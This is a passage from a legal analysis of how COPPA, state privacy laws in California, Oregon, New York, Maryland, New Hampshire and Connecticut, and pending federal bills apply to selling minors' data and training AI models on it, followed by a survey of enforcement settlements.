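California's rule is fairly safe under the narrow reading. Suppose the homework company wants to sell the 10-year-old girl's answers to a textbook publisher. The company can ask her father for both the consent COPPA requires and the consent California requires, and he decides under both laws. Under the broad reading, California's requirement would be invalid because it adds a duty, but the Ninth Circuit rejected an interpretation close to that one.

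The company has a better argument where federal law deliberately doesn't require separate consent, as with disclosures that are integral to an operator's service. If such a disclosure also counted as a sale in California, the company could argue that the state was upsetting a balance the FTC had struck. The state could reply that the FTC only declined to require a second consent and never gave companies a right to proceed without one.

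The same reply applies to methods of checking that an adult is the parent. For example, a company that verifies parents by credit card can satisfy both federal and California law by following California's stricter version of that method.

Complying with COPPA does not replace the CCPA's opt-in. Under section 1798.196 of the California Civil Code, however, the CCPA supplements federal law only where permissible and does not apply where federal law preempts it.

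### Oregon's ban for children under 13

For most processing of a young child's data, Oregon's statute adopts COPPA's requirements, which is close to the parallel liability that the Ninth Circuit allowed. Its ban on sales, however, has no exception for a company that has complied with COPPA and obtained a parent's consent.

Oregon's ban on selling young children's data is most vulnerable to a preemption challenge when a parent has consented to the sale. A company could argue that COPPA's central feature is parental control. Congress could have prohibited these sales but chose to let parents decide, and the FTC strengthened that choice in 2025 by requiring separate consent for disclosure. When Oregon imposes liability for a sale a parent has approved, it arguably overrides the decision federal law gives that parent.

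The state's first reply is that the company can obey both laws by not selling the data. COPPA requires consent before disclosure, but it doesn't entitle a company to disclose data once it has consent. That reply may not be enough, because a state law can obstruct a federal objective even when a company can comply with both laws.

Two Supreme Court cases about cars show how courts decide whether state law can remove a choice that federal rules allow. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court blocked a state-law claim that would have required airbags, because regulators had deliberately preserved the choice to encourage a mix of devices. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules let carmakers choose between two types of seat belt. The Court let a state-law claim proceed because preserving that choice was not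 a significant federal objective.

For Oregon, the question is therefore whether parental choice is one of COPPA's objectives or mainly a means of protecting children. Parents can review their child's data, have it deleted and refuse further use, which suggests that their control matters for its own sake. But an operator can't require more data than an activity reasonably needs, even if a parent agrees, and it can't keep data indefinitely. If federal law already limits what a parent can approve, it is harder to argue that a state obstructs that law by adding another limit.

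COPPA therefore probably does not preempt the ban in the Ninth Circuit. This is a prediction from the court's reasoning, since *Jones v. Google* does not decide the point. The argument for preemption would be stronger if Oregon also stopped parents from consenting to collection and ordinary use, because that would leave little of COPPA's consent system. But the girl's father can still decide whether she uses the app and whether the company trains its own model on her answers.

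Even if a court sided with the company, part of the ban would still apply. COPPA covers only data that an operator collects online from a child, so the preemption clause would not protect the sale of information that the girl's father supplied about her. The clause also would not protect a tutoring charity exempt from COPPA, because it covers only "operators", and COPPA's definition of that term excludes such nonprofits.

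### Rules for teenagers

COPPA's current preemption clause is unlikely to block state rules for ages 13 to 17, because it concerns activities that COPPA describes, and COPPA defines a child as someone under 13. Even the district judge who adopted Google's reading in *Jones v. Google* offered the plaintiffs a chance to replace the young children in the case with people aged 13 to 16.

Leaving teenagers out of a federal law doesn't by itself forbid states to protect them, even though a company could still claim that Congress chose the age of 13 deliberately and meant to leave older children unregulated. California's opt-in requirement for a 14-year-old's data and Oregon's ban on selling it are therefore easier to defend than the equivalent rules for a 10-year-old.

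### Is selling data a form of speech?

A state law that COPPA allows may still violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Companies have argued that collecting, analyzing and selling information is speech. Their main support is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell the records or let drug companies use them for marketing, but other groups could still use them. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketing and the companies that did it. It indicated that a privacy law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances would be a different case.

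NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, used a similar argument against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Among other things, the act restricted collecting, selling or keeping data that a service didn't need, and barred companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being.

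A federal judge blocked the act in 2023, treating its limits on collecting and using data as limits on speech. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept the block on a requirement to assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content. It lifted the rest of the block because the judge had not properly considered the full range of situations where the other provisions would apply. That decision left open whether the limits on data violated the First Amendment. In March 2025 the judge blocked the whole act again, partly because whether it covered a service depended on the service's content. The state appealed.

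The rules on selling children's data are easier to defend than the design code. They apply based on the user's age and the type of transfer, whether the company runs a math app or a newspaper. They also rely on a statutory definition of "sale," while companies have to guess which uses the design code forbids as "materially detrimental."

A court would also have to choose a legal test. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that laws affecting only commercial speech can face intermediate scrutiny. In one version of this test, a law must advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that don't restrict speech usually need only a rational basis.

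If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, Oregon's ban would need more justification than California's opt-in, because a company could point to the opt-in as a less restrictive alternative. Oregon could answer with evidence that teenagers click through consent requests without reading them. Oregon's ban on targeted advertising is more like the Vermont law than its ban on sales is, because the advertising ban singles out a form of marketing.

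### COPPA 2.0 and the KIDS Act

Congress could resolve much of the uncertainty by replacing section 6502(d). The Senate voted to do so on 5 March 2026, when it passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) without objection. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), federal law would displace a state law only to the extent that the two conflict, and states could still enact laws that provide "greater protection to children or teens". Oregon would have a good argument that a ban on selling children's data protects them more than a consent rule does.

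COPPA 2.0 would extend federal protection to teenagers aged 13 through 16. Parents would consent for children under 13, and teenagers would consent for themselves. The bill would also ban targeted advertising to both groups. The consent rule would cover operators of child-directed services and operators with actual knowledge of a user's age or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". This knowledge standard is broader than COPPA's current test for general-audience services, though the bill would not require companies to collect ages or install age checks.

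The Senate text doesn't mention AI training, but several provisions would restrict it. The homework company would need the 14-year-old boy's consent before collecting his answers, and fresh consent before using them for a materially different purpose. It could not keep them longer than reasonably necessary to provide a service he had requested. On a plain reading, this limit would make it difficult to keep old answers to train a future product, even if the company had listed training in its notice. The current COPPA rule is more flexible because it ties retention to the company's purposes for collecting the data.

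The House did not immediately take up the Senate bill, which LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists as "held at the desk" on 16 March. On 29 June, the House passed its own version of COPPA 2.0 as part of a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The vote was 267–117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

The House version sets different ages. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would extend COPPA to children up to 14 and give new privacy protections to teenagers up to 17. The law firm Pillsbury says the bill would also add duties on consent, deletion and retention. These duties could affect AI training indirectly, as the Senate's provisions would. The bill's privacy title would apply when a company "should have known" that a user was a minor.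 The Congressional Research Service expects courts to treat that standard as easier to prove than willful disregard.

Preemption was one of the main disputes in the House. Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee had complained that an earlier version of the bill would remove too many state laws without an adequate federal standard, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, negotiated a change. The version that passed preempts only conflicting state laws and preserves those that give minors greater protection.

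According to the Congressional Research Service, a state probably could not prohibit gaming platforms from limiting users' purchases, because that would conflict with the bill's own safeguards, but it might be able to give parents more controls than the bill requires. Oregon's ban is more like the second example, although a company could again argue that removing a parent's choice obstructs the federal scheme. The bill's express protection for stricter state laws would make that argument harder than it is under COPPA's current clause.

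### A federal ban on training

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would go further on AI training than either state's privacy law. The August 2026 substitute text, by Senator Edward Markey, who also sponsored COPPA 2.0, would protect everyone under 18. A company that offers an AI chatbot could not train an algorithm on a user's personal data, or transfer the data to a third party for training, if it knows the user is a minor or if that knowledge is fairly implied from the circumstances. Neither the minor nor a parent could waive the ban.

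Parental consent appears only in a rule about the chatbot's memory. By default, the chatbot could use a minor's data to shape its replies only within a session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. A parent could extend these limits, but no session could last more than 30 days.

If the homework app includes a chatbot, the training ban would cover a 14-year-old's messages about fractions. Read literally, the ban would also cover his answers to ordinary exercises, because it applies to all the personal data of a minor who uses the chatbot. On that reading, the company couldn't lawfully use those answers to train a model that picks exercises, even though California and Oregon probably allow this without consent if the company disclosed it at sign-up.

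The bill makes an exception for identifying and addressing risks of harm to users. A company could probably rely on it to train a filter that recognizes messages about self-harm. The company might also try to describe general improvements to its chatbot as safety work, and the bill doesn't define "harm".

The bill would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the bill does. A weaker state law would not exempt companies from the bill. Oregon currently lets the girl's father consent to training on her data, but the federal ban would apply even if he consented.

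The Senate Commerce Committee advanced four child-safety bills on 5 August, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Youth AI Privacy Act was probably among them, because Daly described it as one of four bills the committee was considering that week.

### Bills that could displace state law

A general privacy law, such as the proposed SECURE Data Act, could threaten the state rules more than any of these children's bills. If Congress displaced every state law on the same subject, California's opt-in and Oregon's ban could become unenforceable even though companies can comply with both state and federal law.

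The KIDS Act does not preempt state AI laws, but Senate Republicans were expected to take up such preemption, POLITICO reported. According to Brookings, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to combine her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on harmful platform design, with preemption of some state AI laws.

The effect on children's data would depend on how Congress defined an AI law. California's required risk assessments for training certain AI systems would be easy to classify as AI laws. The rules on selling children's data would be harder to classify that way, because they apply whether or not the buyer trains a model. Oregon's consent rule for sensitive data is equally general, but an AI developer could argue that applying it to training amounts to regulating AI.

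## Which state laws go beyond consent to sale?

California's opt-in and Oregon's ban apply when a company sells a child's data, so neither stops the company from using that data to train its own AI model. Some newer state laws restrict that training. A California law signed in September 2026 forbids education companies to train AI on pupils' data, and New York requires a teenager's consent for most uses of their data that a service doesn't strictly need. Maryland, New Hampshire and Connecticut ban sales of children's data, and Maryland and Connecticut also limit a company's own use of it.

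### California's new student privacy law

Governor Newsom signed AB 1159 on 10 September 2026. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), rewrites two student privacy laws, one for preschool and one for kindergarten through 12th grade, and adds a third for colleges. The college law starts on 1 July 2027. The act sets no separate date for the other changes, so they take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule.

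The 2014 school law restricted the sale of pupils' data long before AB 1159. But it covered a service only if the operator had designed and marketed it for school purposes and knew that it was used primarily for those purposes. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored AB 1159, complained that this left it unclear which companies had to comply. It also pointed out that about 2.9 million college students had no such protection. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill's author, Assemblymember Dawn Addis, said that the older laws lacked an accessible way to enforce them and did not address AI training.

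AB 1159 drops the word "primarily" and changes "designed and marketed" to "designed or marketed". School purposes are those that customarily take place at the direction of a school or teacher, including instruction at home. The homework app would probably qualify even if a family in Sacramento downloaded it without a school being involved, because teachers customarily assign homework. The act also covers companies that work on an operator's behalf, such as the vendor of the app's chatbot.

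The definition of an operator has no revenue or user threshold and does not exclude nonprofits. It covers an app with $4 million in revenue that is too small for the CCPA, and a tutoring charity if it offers an online service for schoolwork. The operator has to know that people use its service for school, but it doesn't have to know any pupil's age. A 17-year-old in 12th grade gets the same protection as a 10-year-old.

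### How far the training ban goes

An operator may not knowingly use "covered information" to train generative AI or develop any other AI system. Covered information is identifiable information that comes from pupils, parents or schools, or that the service gathers about a pupil. It includes test results, messages, voice recordings and search activity. The ban has no exception for consent, so neither a parent nor a school can waive it.

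The next subdivision makes the ban less certain. It allows an operator to use information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service, despite the listed prohibitions. If the homework company trains its exercise picker on the brother's and sister's answers, it could say that it is improving its own app. It could also cite a provision that preserves the use of pupils' data for adaptive learning, which is what an exercise picker does. On this reading, the ban mainly covers models that a company builds for other purposes, such as screening job applicants.

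The bill's history supports a stricter reading. An earlier version would have allowed training that furthered a school purpose and benefited the school. Legislators removed that exception, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026) show. They would have had little reason to remove it if the improvement clause already allowed the same training. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also described one amendment as clarifying that operators and their vendors could train generative AI only on deidentified data.

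A court could reconcile the provisions by letting the company use the boy's answers to choose his next exercise and to find out why the geometry lesson crashes, but not to train a model. That reading would give the ban a practical effect, though a company could reasonably rely on the broad words "developing" and "improving" to justify training. No court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

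Companies may still use deidentified data to improve educational products, but under stricter conditions than the CCPA's. The data must not identify a particular pupil, household or school. Before using the data, the company must also let the school it serves review its deidentification methods. If the school reviews them, the company can use the data only if the school finds the methods sufficient. But the act doesn't require schools to review the methods, and many may lack the staff to judge whether a million chat messages could identify anyone.

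General-audience services fall outside the act unless their operators designed or marketed them for school. If the boy pastes his essay into an ordinary chatbot, AB 1159 does not stop the developer from training on it. If the same developer sells a version of the chatbot to schools, the act should cover what pupils type into that version.

### Sales, lawsuits and objections

AB 1159 also bans the sale of pupils' information, with narrow exceptions. For example, a testing company can sell scores to colleges or scholarship organizations for admissions and financial aid if a contract restricts how the recipient uses them. The homework company itself can also be sold, but the buyer must still follow the act for the pupil data it acquires. This condition is stricter than the one Oregon's privacy law sets for such deals.

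Pupils and parents can sue. If a pupil has suffered actual damages, a court can award those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, along with punitive damages and legal fees. The pupil must first give the company 60 days' notice, and the company can defeat an individual suit by correcting the problem. It is unclear what would count as a correction once a company has trained a model on the pupil's messages. The pupil may also find it hard to prove damages if the model never reproduces those messages.

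TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two industry groups, opposed the bill (Echelman, 2026, *Tech companies are selling kids' data*). Unions representing teachers, nurses and college professors supported it.

The exception that legislators removed points to a reasonable objection. A tutoring model trained on general web text may explain fractions poorly to a 10-year-old, and children's wrong answers would be among the best material for improving it. If the strict reading is correct, a school can't permit training on those answers even when every parent agrees, unless the company first deidentifies them. Deidentification may be practical for multiple-choice answers, but it is much harder for conversations.

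### California's failed attempts at a wider rule

AB 1159 protects pupils when they use products for school. Two earlier bills would have protected children in other settings too, but Newsom vetoed both.

AB 1949 (2024) would have extended the consent requirement to a company's own use of a minor's data. The homework company would have needed the boy's consent, and a parent's consent for his sister, before it trained even the exercise picker on their data. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it would make businesses distinguish adults from minors when they collect data. He also thought such a fundamental change to the CCPA could have unanticipated effects on businesses and consumers, and unclear effects on children's privacy. California's device age signal will weaken the first objection from 2027.

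An early version of AB 1064 (2025), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required consent before a company trained AI on a child's personal data. The narrower final version focused on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It would have barred companies from offering them to children if the chatbots could foreseeably cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that restrictions this broad might unintentionally stop minors from using conversational AI at all. His objection concerned access to chatbots, so the veto is little evidence of his view on consent to training.

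Bauer-Kahan had also tried to add rules on AI training to the CCPA itself, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2877* (2024). That bill did not become law either, and the CCPA still has no opt-in specifically for training. The training restriction that succeeded in 2026, in AB 1159, applies only to education.

### New York's consent rule for unnecessary uses

New York already has a rule for teenagers much like the one AB 1949 proposed. Its Child Data Protection Act took effect on 20 June 2025 (New York State Senate's *New York Child Data Protection Act*). It protects people under 18 if the operator knows their age or the service is primarily directed to minors. An operator must also treat a user as a minor if the user's device signals that they are one, for example through a browser plug-in or privacy setting (Morrison Foerster's *The New York Child Data Protection Act*). The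 Act would probably cover a homework app made for pupils even if the operator didn't know anyone's birth date.

For children under 13, the act allows whatever processing COPPA allows. For ages 13 to 17, a company needs informed consent unless the processing is "strictly necessary" for one of the purposes in section 899-ff. In substance, these are:

- providing or maintaining a product or service that the user requested;
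- running the company's internal business operations;
- finding and repairing technical errors;
- preventing fraud, illegal activity and security threats;
- complying with the law and handling legal claims;
- protecting someone's vital interests.

The act excludes research and development from internal business operations, and training a new AI model is research and development in the ordinary sense. Hintze Law's *New York legislature advances New York Child Data Protection Act* lists research and development among the uses that are not strictly necessary, along with marketing, advertising and providing products to third parties.

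A company might instead argue that training "maintains" the service. That argument would be weak for the exercise picker, because the app already works and better recommendations would only improve it. It is more plausible for a filter that detects attempts to take over pupils' accounts, if the filter stops working without retraining on recent attacks. These are interpretations of the statute, which does not mention AI training.

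To train on a 14-year-old New Yorker's answers, the homework company will therefore usually need his consent. It must request this separately from any other transaction, tell him that the processing isn't strictly necessary and that he can refuse and keep using the service, and make refusing the most prominent option. California only requires the two choices to be equally prominent, so New York's rule would probably lead more teenagers to refuse.

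New York's act gives a 14-year-old more control over AI training than it gives the parent of a 10-year-old. The 14-year-old can refuse to have their data used for training and still use the app. For the 10-year-old, New York follows COPPA, which doesn't expressly give the parent that choice.

The act already applies, but its details remain unsettled. The state attorney general's final rules were still pending in July 2026, according to the legal tracker Ungovr (2026). The office had begun asking for comments by September 2024, when the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) responded to its advance notice. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the office later issued guidance on which services are primarily directed to minors and what is strictly necessary, and said it would consider good-faith efforts to comply while businesses wait for further rules.

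### Maryland's and New Hampshire's bans on sale

Maryland bans more sales of minors' data than Oregon does. A company may not sell a consumer's data or use it for targeted advertising if the company "knew or should have known" that the consumer is under 18 (provision reproduced by Counsel Stack). The ban applies regardless of consent, according to Manatt's *Now in Effect*. The act took effect on 1 October 2025, with enforcement from 1 April 2026 (Langham, 2026, in *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act*).

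Maryland's knowledge test may matter as much as its higher age limit. A company that sells data from a cartoon game might try to argue in Oregon that it never asked its users' ages. It can't rely on that argument in Maryland, because it should have known that children play cartoon games.

Maryland's rule on sensitive data also restricts training. A company may collect or process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. Sensitive data includes the data of children under 13, and the rule has no exception for consent. On a plain reading, the homework company could not train an unrelated model on a 10-year-old's answers even if her father agreed, and it would struggle to justify training the exercise picker on them. One of the act's general exemptions might still help the company. A 14-year-old's age alone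 does not make his answers sensitive, so the rule doesn't protect most of them.

New Hampshire's HB 1460 is much narrower. It adds one duty for companies: "Not sell a child's personal data" (the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2026-1273s to HB1460* (2026)). The ban protects children under 13 and starts on 1 January 2027. For ages 13 to 15, New Hampshire keeps its existing rule, which allows sales and targeted advertising with consent (Ungovr's *New Hampshire* (2026)). From 2027, the state's rules will therefore resemble Oregon's for children under 13 and California's for ages 13 to 15.

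The new text does not mention whether the company knows the person is a child, so read literally, it also bans selling a child's data by mistake. Ungovr describes it as a ban on selling the data of a "known" child, which is the reading a company would want a court to adopt.

The bill was more contested than Oregon's. The House passed an earlier version by 214–145 in February 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1460-FN* (2026), before the Senate substituted the current wording. The state's Department of Justice testified that the law could affect its ability to investigate and prosecute COPPA violations, Valley News reported, but Governor Kelly Ayotte signed it in June. The new duty covers only sales, so it does not affect a company that trains its own model.

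### Connecticut's limits on use

Connecticut used to let companies sell minors' data or use it for targeted advertising if they had opt-in consent. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) bans both from 1 July 2026, even with consent, for companies that offer an online service to people they know are under 18 or whose ages they willfully disregard. The state amended its privacy law again in 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) lists no change to these rules.

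The 2025 act also lets the company process a minor's data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service, and keep it no longer than that. The processing must serve the purpose the company disclosed when it collected the data, or one necessary for and compatible with that purpose. Companies could previously avoid these limits by obtaining consent, but they no longer can. *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* (Kim, 2025) describes the earlier exception as unusual for basic limits of this kind. The limits would now forbid the homework company from training hiring software on a Hartford teenager's answers, even if he and his parents agreed.

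Connecticut still allows consent to profiling used in significant automated decisions about matters such as education or jobs. The minor can consent, or a parent if the child is under 13. A 15-year-old could therefore let a scholarship program use software to score his application, which Oregon's law generally forbids. Kim gives scholarship quizzes as an example of the opportunities this exception leaves open.

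Two exceptions weaken the limits on training. Like Oregon, Connecticut exempts "internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". If a court applied that phrase to ordinary product development, the company could train its exercise picker and perhaps the hiring software. Another exemption covers internal operations that are "reasonably aligned with the expectations of a minor". This wording makes clear that the minor's expectations count, while California's regulations leave unclear whose expectations matter.

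The limits also don't apply to services that a school or other educational body uses and directs. If a Hartford school ran the homework app for its pupils, the company wouldn't be subject to these particular limits, whereas AB 1159 would apply if the school were in California. Connecticut's limits would apply if a family downloaded the app at home.

### Disclosing the training of language models

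Since July 2026, Connecticut has also required every company covered by its privacy law to state in its privacy notice whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. The duty applies to data about people of all ages, and it covers a company's own training even if no sale or third party is involved.

The provision only requires disclosure. A company must say "whether" it trains on personal data, but the provision doesn't expressly require it to identify the data, the model or the children affected. The provision also doesn't require a company to disclose that it trains an image generator or a small model that picks exercises, and it doesn't give anyone a right to object.

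The statement could even help the company, because Connecticut's limits on minors' data depend partly on the purpose disclosed at collection, and a notice that mentions training makes it harder to argue that training is a new purpose. The company would still have to show that the training is reasonably necessary for the service or falls within an exemption. For parents and regulators, the statement is mainly useful as evidence, since a company that tells Connecticut residents it trains language models on personal data will have trouble denying it to families in Oregon.

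### Which laws reach a company's own training?

The table compares how these laws apply when a company trains its own model on identifiable data about minors and shares nothing with anyone else. COPPA's requirements for children under 13 also apply.

| Law | Whom it protects | Effect on the company's own training | Can consent permit more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1159 (schools from January 2027) | Preschool to 12th grade; college students from July 2027 | Banned for education services; uncertain if the training improves the operator's own service | No |
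| New York | Under 13 | Allowed if it complies with COPPA | Yes, a parent's |
| New York | 13 to 17 | Allowed only if strictly necessary for a listed purpose | Yes, the teenager's |
| Connecticut, limits on use | Under 18 | Must be reasonably necessary for the service; internal research is exempt | No |
| Connecticut, privacy notice | All ages | Must disclose whether it trains large language models on personal data | Not relevant |
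| Maryland, sensitive data | Under 13 | Allowed only if strictly necessary for the requested service | No |
| Maryland, ban on sale | Under 18 | None | Not relevant |
| New Hampshire, HB 1460 (from January 2027) | Under 13 | None | Not relevant |

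## How have these rules been enforced?

California has announced several settlements over the sale or sharing of minors' data, but none concerned AI training. Oregon does not appear to have announced any case under its 2026 ban on sales. The FTC has gone further than either state on AI by making companies destroy models they built from improperly obtained data, including children's data.

### Who can bring a case, and for how much

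Two California bodies enforce the CCPA. The Attorney General sues, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, imposes fines through its own proceedings. Only Oregon's Attorney General can enforce the OCPA. The FTC is the main enforcer of COPPA, but state attorneys general can also sue under it in federal court.

| Law | Main enforcers | Maximum penalty per violation | Can a family sue? |
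|---|---|---|---|
| CCPA | Attorney General; CalPrivacy | $2,663, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves a known under-16 | Only over certain data breaches |
| OCPA | Attorney General | $7,500 | No |
| COPPA | FTC; state attorneys general | $53,088 in FTC cases (2025 figure) | No |

California's higher maximum penalty for violations involving children the company knows are under 16 applies even if the company broke the rule by accident. If the homework company sold the data of 1,000 such pupils without consent, and a court counted each child as one violation, the maximum would be almost $8 million. Settlements have been far smaller. In 2025, one games company paid $1.4 million, which equals the maximum for about 175 such violations.

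States that sue under COPPA can seek court orders and compensation for their residents, but not the federal penalty. California, Oregon and other states included COPPA claims in a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a proposed settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. Much of the dispute was about how Meta designed its platforms, so the $17 billion figure is a poor guide to what a COPPA violation costs.

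A family can't use the CCPA to sue a company for selling a child's answers without asking. The act allows private suits only when someone steals certain unencrypted data because a company had poor security. Damages are $107 to $799 per person per incident, or the actual loss if greater. The other ways to sue are also limited. *Jones v. Google* allows state-law claims over conduct that COPPA forbids, and AB 1159 will let pupils and parents sue education companies.

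Oregon initially had to notify a company of a fixable violation and give it 30 days to correct it before suing, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). That requirement ended on 1 January 2026, the day the ban on selling under-16s' data took effect, so a company that breaks the ban has no right to a warning.

### California's settlements over minors' data

By late January 2026, California's Attorney General had announced six settlements under the CCPA (California Attorney General's Office, *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). Three of them involved minors' data.

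The first was with Tilting Point Media, which published a phone game called "SpongeBob: Krusty Cook-Off". The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office (2024), which worked on the case with the Attorney General, alleged that the company had collected and shared children's data without parental consent, in violation of the CCPA and COPPA. The game asked players' ages, but according to the complaint it did not ask neutrally, so children had little reason to answer truthfully. The company had also misconfigured software kits from other firms, which then collected children's data and passed it on. Tilting Point paid $500,000 and had to obtain parental consent and configure other firms' software more carefully.

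A developer can easily break the law without deciding to sell any data. For example, if a developer installs an advertising kit and leaves one setting wrong, the kit can send a nine-year-old's data to an advertising network.

The Sling TV case of October 2025 went further on what a company can know about age. Sling TV, an internet television service, targeted advertisements using data such as viewers' age, gender, location and income. The Attorney General alleged that it neither offered children's profiles with less targeted advertising nor obtained opt-in consent when under-16s were likely to be watching. According to the law firm Kilpatrick's summary, *California Attorney General Rob Bonta has reached a $530,000 settlement* (2025), the evidence of age came from demographic data Sling bought and from the shows people watched.

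According to the summary, Sling "knew or should have known" that children were using the service. This standard is looser than the statute's, but the allegation suggests that the Attorney General reads willful disregard broadly. A subscriber's age doesn't reveal who is watching, but a company that has bought data about a household and can see hours of cartoons playing there has some evidence that children are. Sling settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the question.

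The California Attorney General's Office's *[Proposed] Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* set the payment at $530,000, in two equal parts, and required Sling to:

- let customers create children's profiles on which selling, sharing and advertising based on third-party data are off by default;
- turn off selling, sharing and cross-service targeted advertising on channels made for children or for minors aged 13 to 15, starting with a list that includes Nickelodeon and Cartoon Network;
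- delete the data it held on viewers it actually knew were under 16;
- report to the state each year for three years on how well it was complying.

Sling must decide which channels are made for young viewers using criteria very close to the FTC's for child-directed services. The CCPA's opt-in has no such test, so the Attorney General's settlement adds a protection that the statute does not expressly provide. This protection applies whether or not Sling knows who is watching. The settlement binds only Sling and its affiliates and successors.

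It was simpler to show that the company knew its players' ages in the case against Jam City, which makes phone games based on franchises such as Harry Potter and Frozen. Jam City allegedly passed device identifiers, internet addresses and records of in-game purchases to advertising and analytics companies, MediaPost reported. Several of its games asked for the player's age and had a child version that did not sell or share data. But some of them offered the child version only to players under 13, according to TrueVault, and the National Law Review puts the number of such games at six. In those games, Jam City sold or shared the data of players who had told it they were 13 to 15.

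Whoever built those age screens most likely designed them for COPPA and forgot that California's limit is 16. The California Attorney General's Office also said in *Attorney General Bonta Secures $1.4 Million Settlement with Mobile App Gaming Company* (2025) that none of Jam City's 21 apps offered a compliant opt-out. The company had to pay $1.4 million, add opt-outs inside its apps, and stop selling or sharing the data of 13- to 15-year-olds without their consent.

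### School tickets and student records

CalPrivacy brought its first case involving students in 2026, against PlayOn Sports, which sells digital tickets to school games, plays and proms through its GoFan service. About 1,400 California schools use the company's platforms. According to CalPrivacy's *Youth Sports Media Company to Pay $1.10 Million Fine* (2026), PlayOn used tracking technology to target advertisements at ticketholders. People allegedly had to press "agree" to the tracking before they could show their tickets at the door. To opt out, they had to use advertising industry websites, because PlayOn did not provide its own method.

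PlayOn must pay the fine, assess its risks, write readable disclosures and offer proper opt-outs. The order also requires it to follow the opt-in rule for ages 13 to 15. But the agency described violations of notice and opt-out requirements, which protect people of any age, and it did not allege that PlayOn knew which ticketholders were under 16. A company that sells prom and football tickets through high schools obviously has many customers aged 14 and 15. The case does not settle whether ignoring that fact amounts to willful disregard of a particular pupil's age.

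Some larger payments have come from cases that were not mainly about children. In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million for failing to honor opt-outs fully, which was then the largest CCPA settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). As Mondaq describes the terms, Disney must "continue" not to sell or share the data of known under-16s without consent, which does not read like a finding that it had sold or shared such data. In November, FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over advertising trackers on its website (Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*).

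California has also begun to enforce its separate law on school data, which AB 1159 rewrites. In November 2025, California, Connecticut and New York announced settlements totaling $5.1 million with Illuminate Education, a software company whose 2021 data breach affected three million Californian students. A hacker had logged in with the credentials of an employee who left years earlier. California's share was $3.25 million, more than Tilting Point, Sling and Jam City paid combined. The case concerned security, so education companies can learn little from it about how the state will treat selling students' data or training AI on it.

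### Why no California case has reached training

Investigators can collect evidence of advertising trackers from outside a company, but they cannot do the same for training, because the company can copy children's chats between its own servers without anyone noticing. Training is also harder to challenge legally. A prosecutor who finds a tracker in a children's game can cite the opt-in rule, while a case about training depends on what people reasonably expect.

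California's Attorney General has started to make arguments of that kind. In January 2026 he wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels to ask whether they used personal data to set individual prices. His office said that such pricing may violate the CCPA's "purpose limitation principle", which would also restrict the homework company if it trained hiring software on the boy's answers. The inquiry was not about children or AI training, and an inquiry carries far less weight than a judgment, but it suggests that the state believes it can enforce the limit on secondary use.

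CalPrivacy could also look for AI training, particularly once companies start submitting information about their risk assessments, but its resources are modest for the size of the job. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* lists 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million, which also has to cover writing regulations, educating the public and running a system for deleting data held by data brokers. The agency shares information with attorneys general in other states, including Oregon's.

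### Oregon's complaints

In the OCPA's first year, the Oregon Department of Justice received 214 complaints through its website. It judged that 130 concerned the act, then set aside 39 because the organization or the data was exempt. From the remaining 91, it opened and closed 38 matters by sending companies letters that gave them a chance to correct the problem. Other complaints were still open, duplicated another complaint, or involved companies that turned out to be complying or too small for the act to apply.

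Data brokers were the most common subject of complaints, with 62, and deletion was the right most often at issue, with 77. The department did not count complaints about minors separately. Its one example involving age was a customer who mistyped a birth date when opening an account. The company's system classed the customer as a very young child, and its automated help offered no way to correct the mistake.

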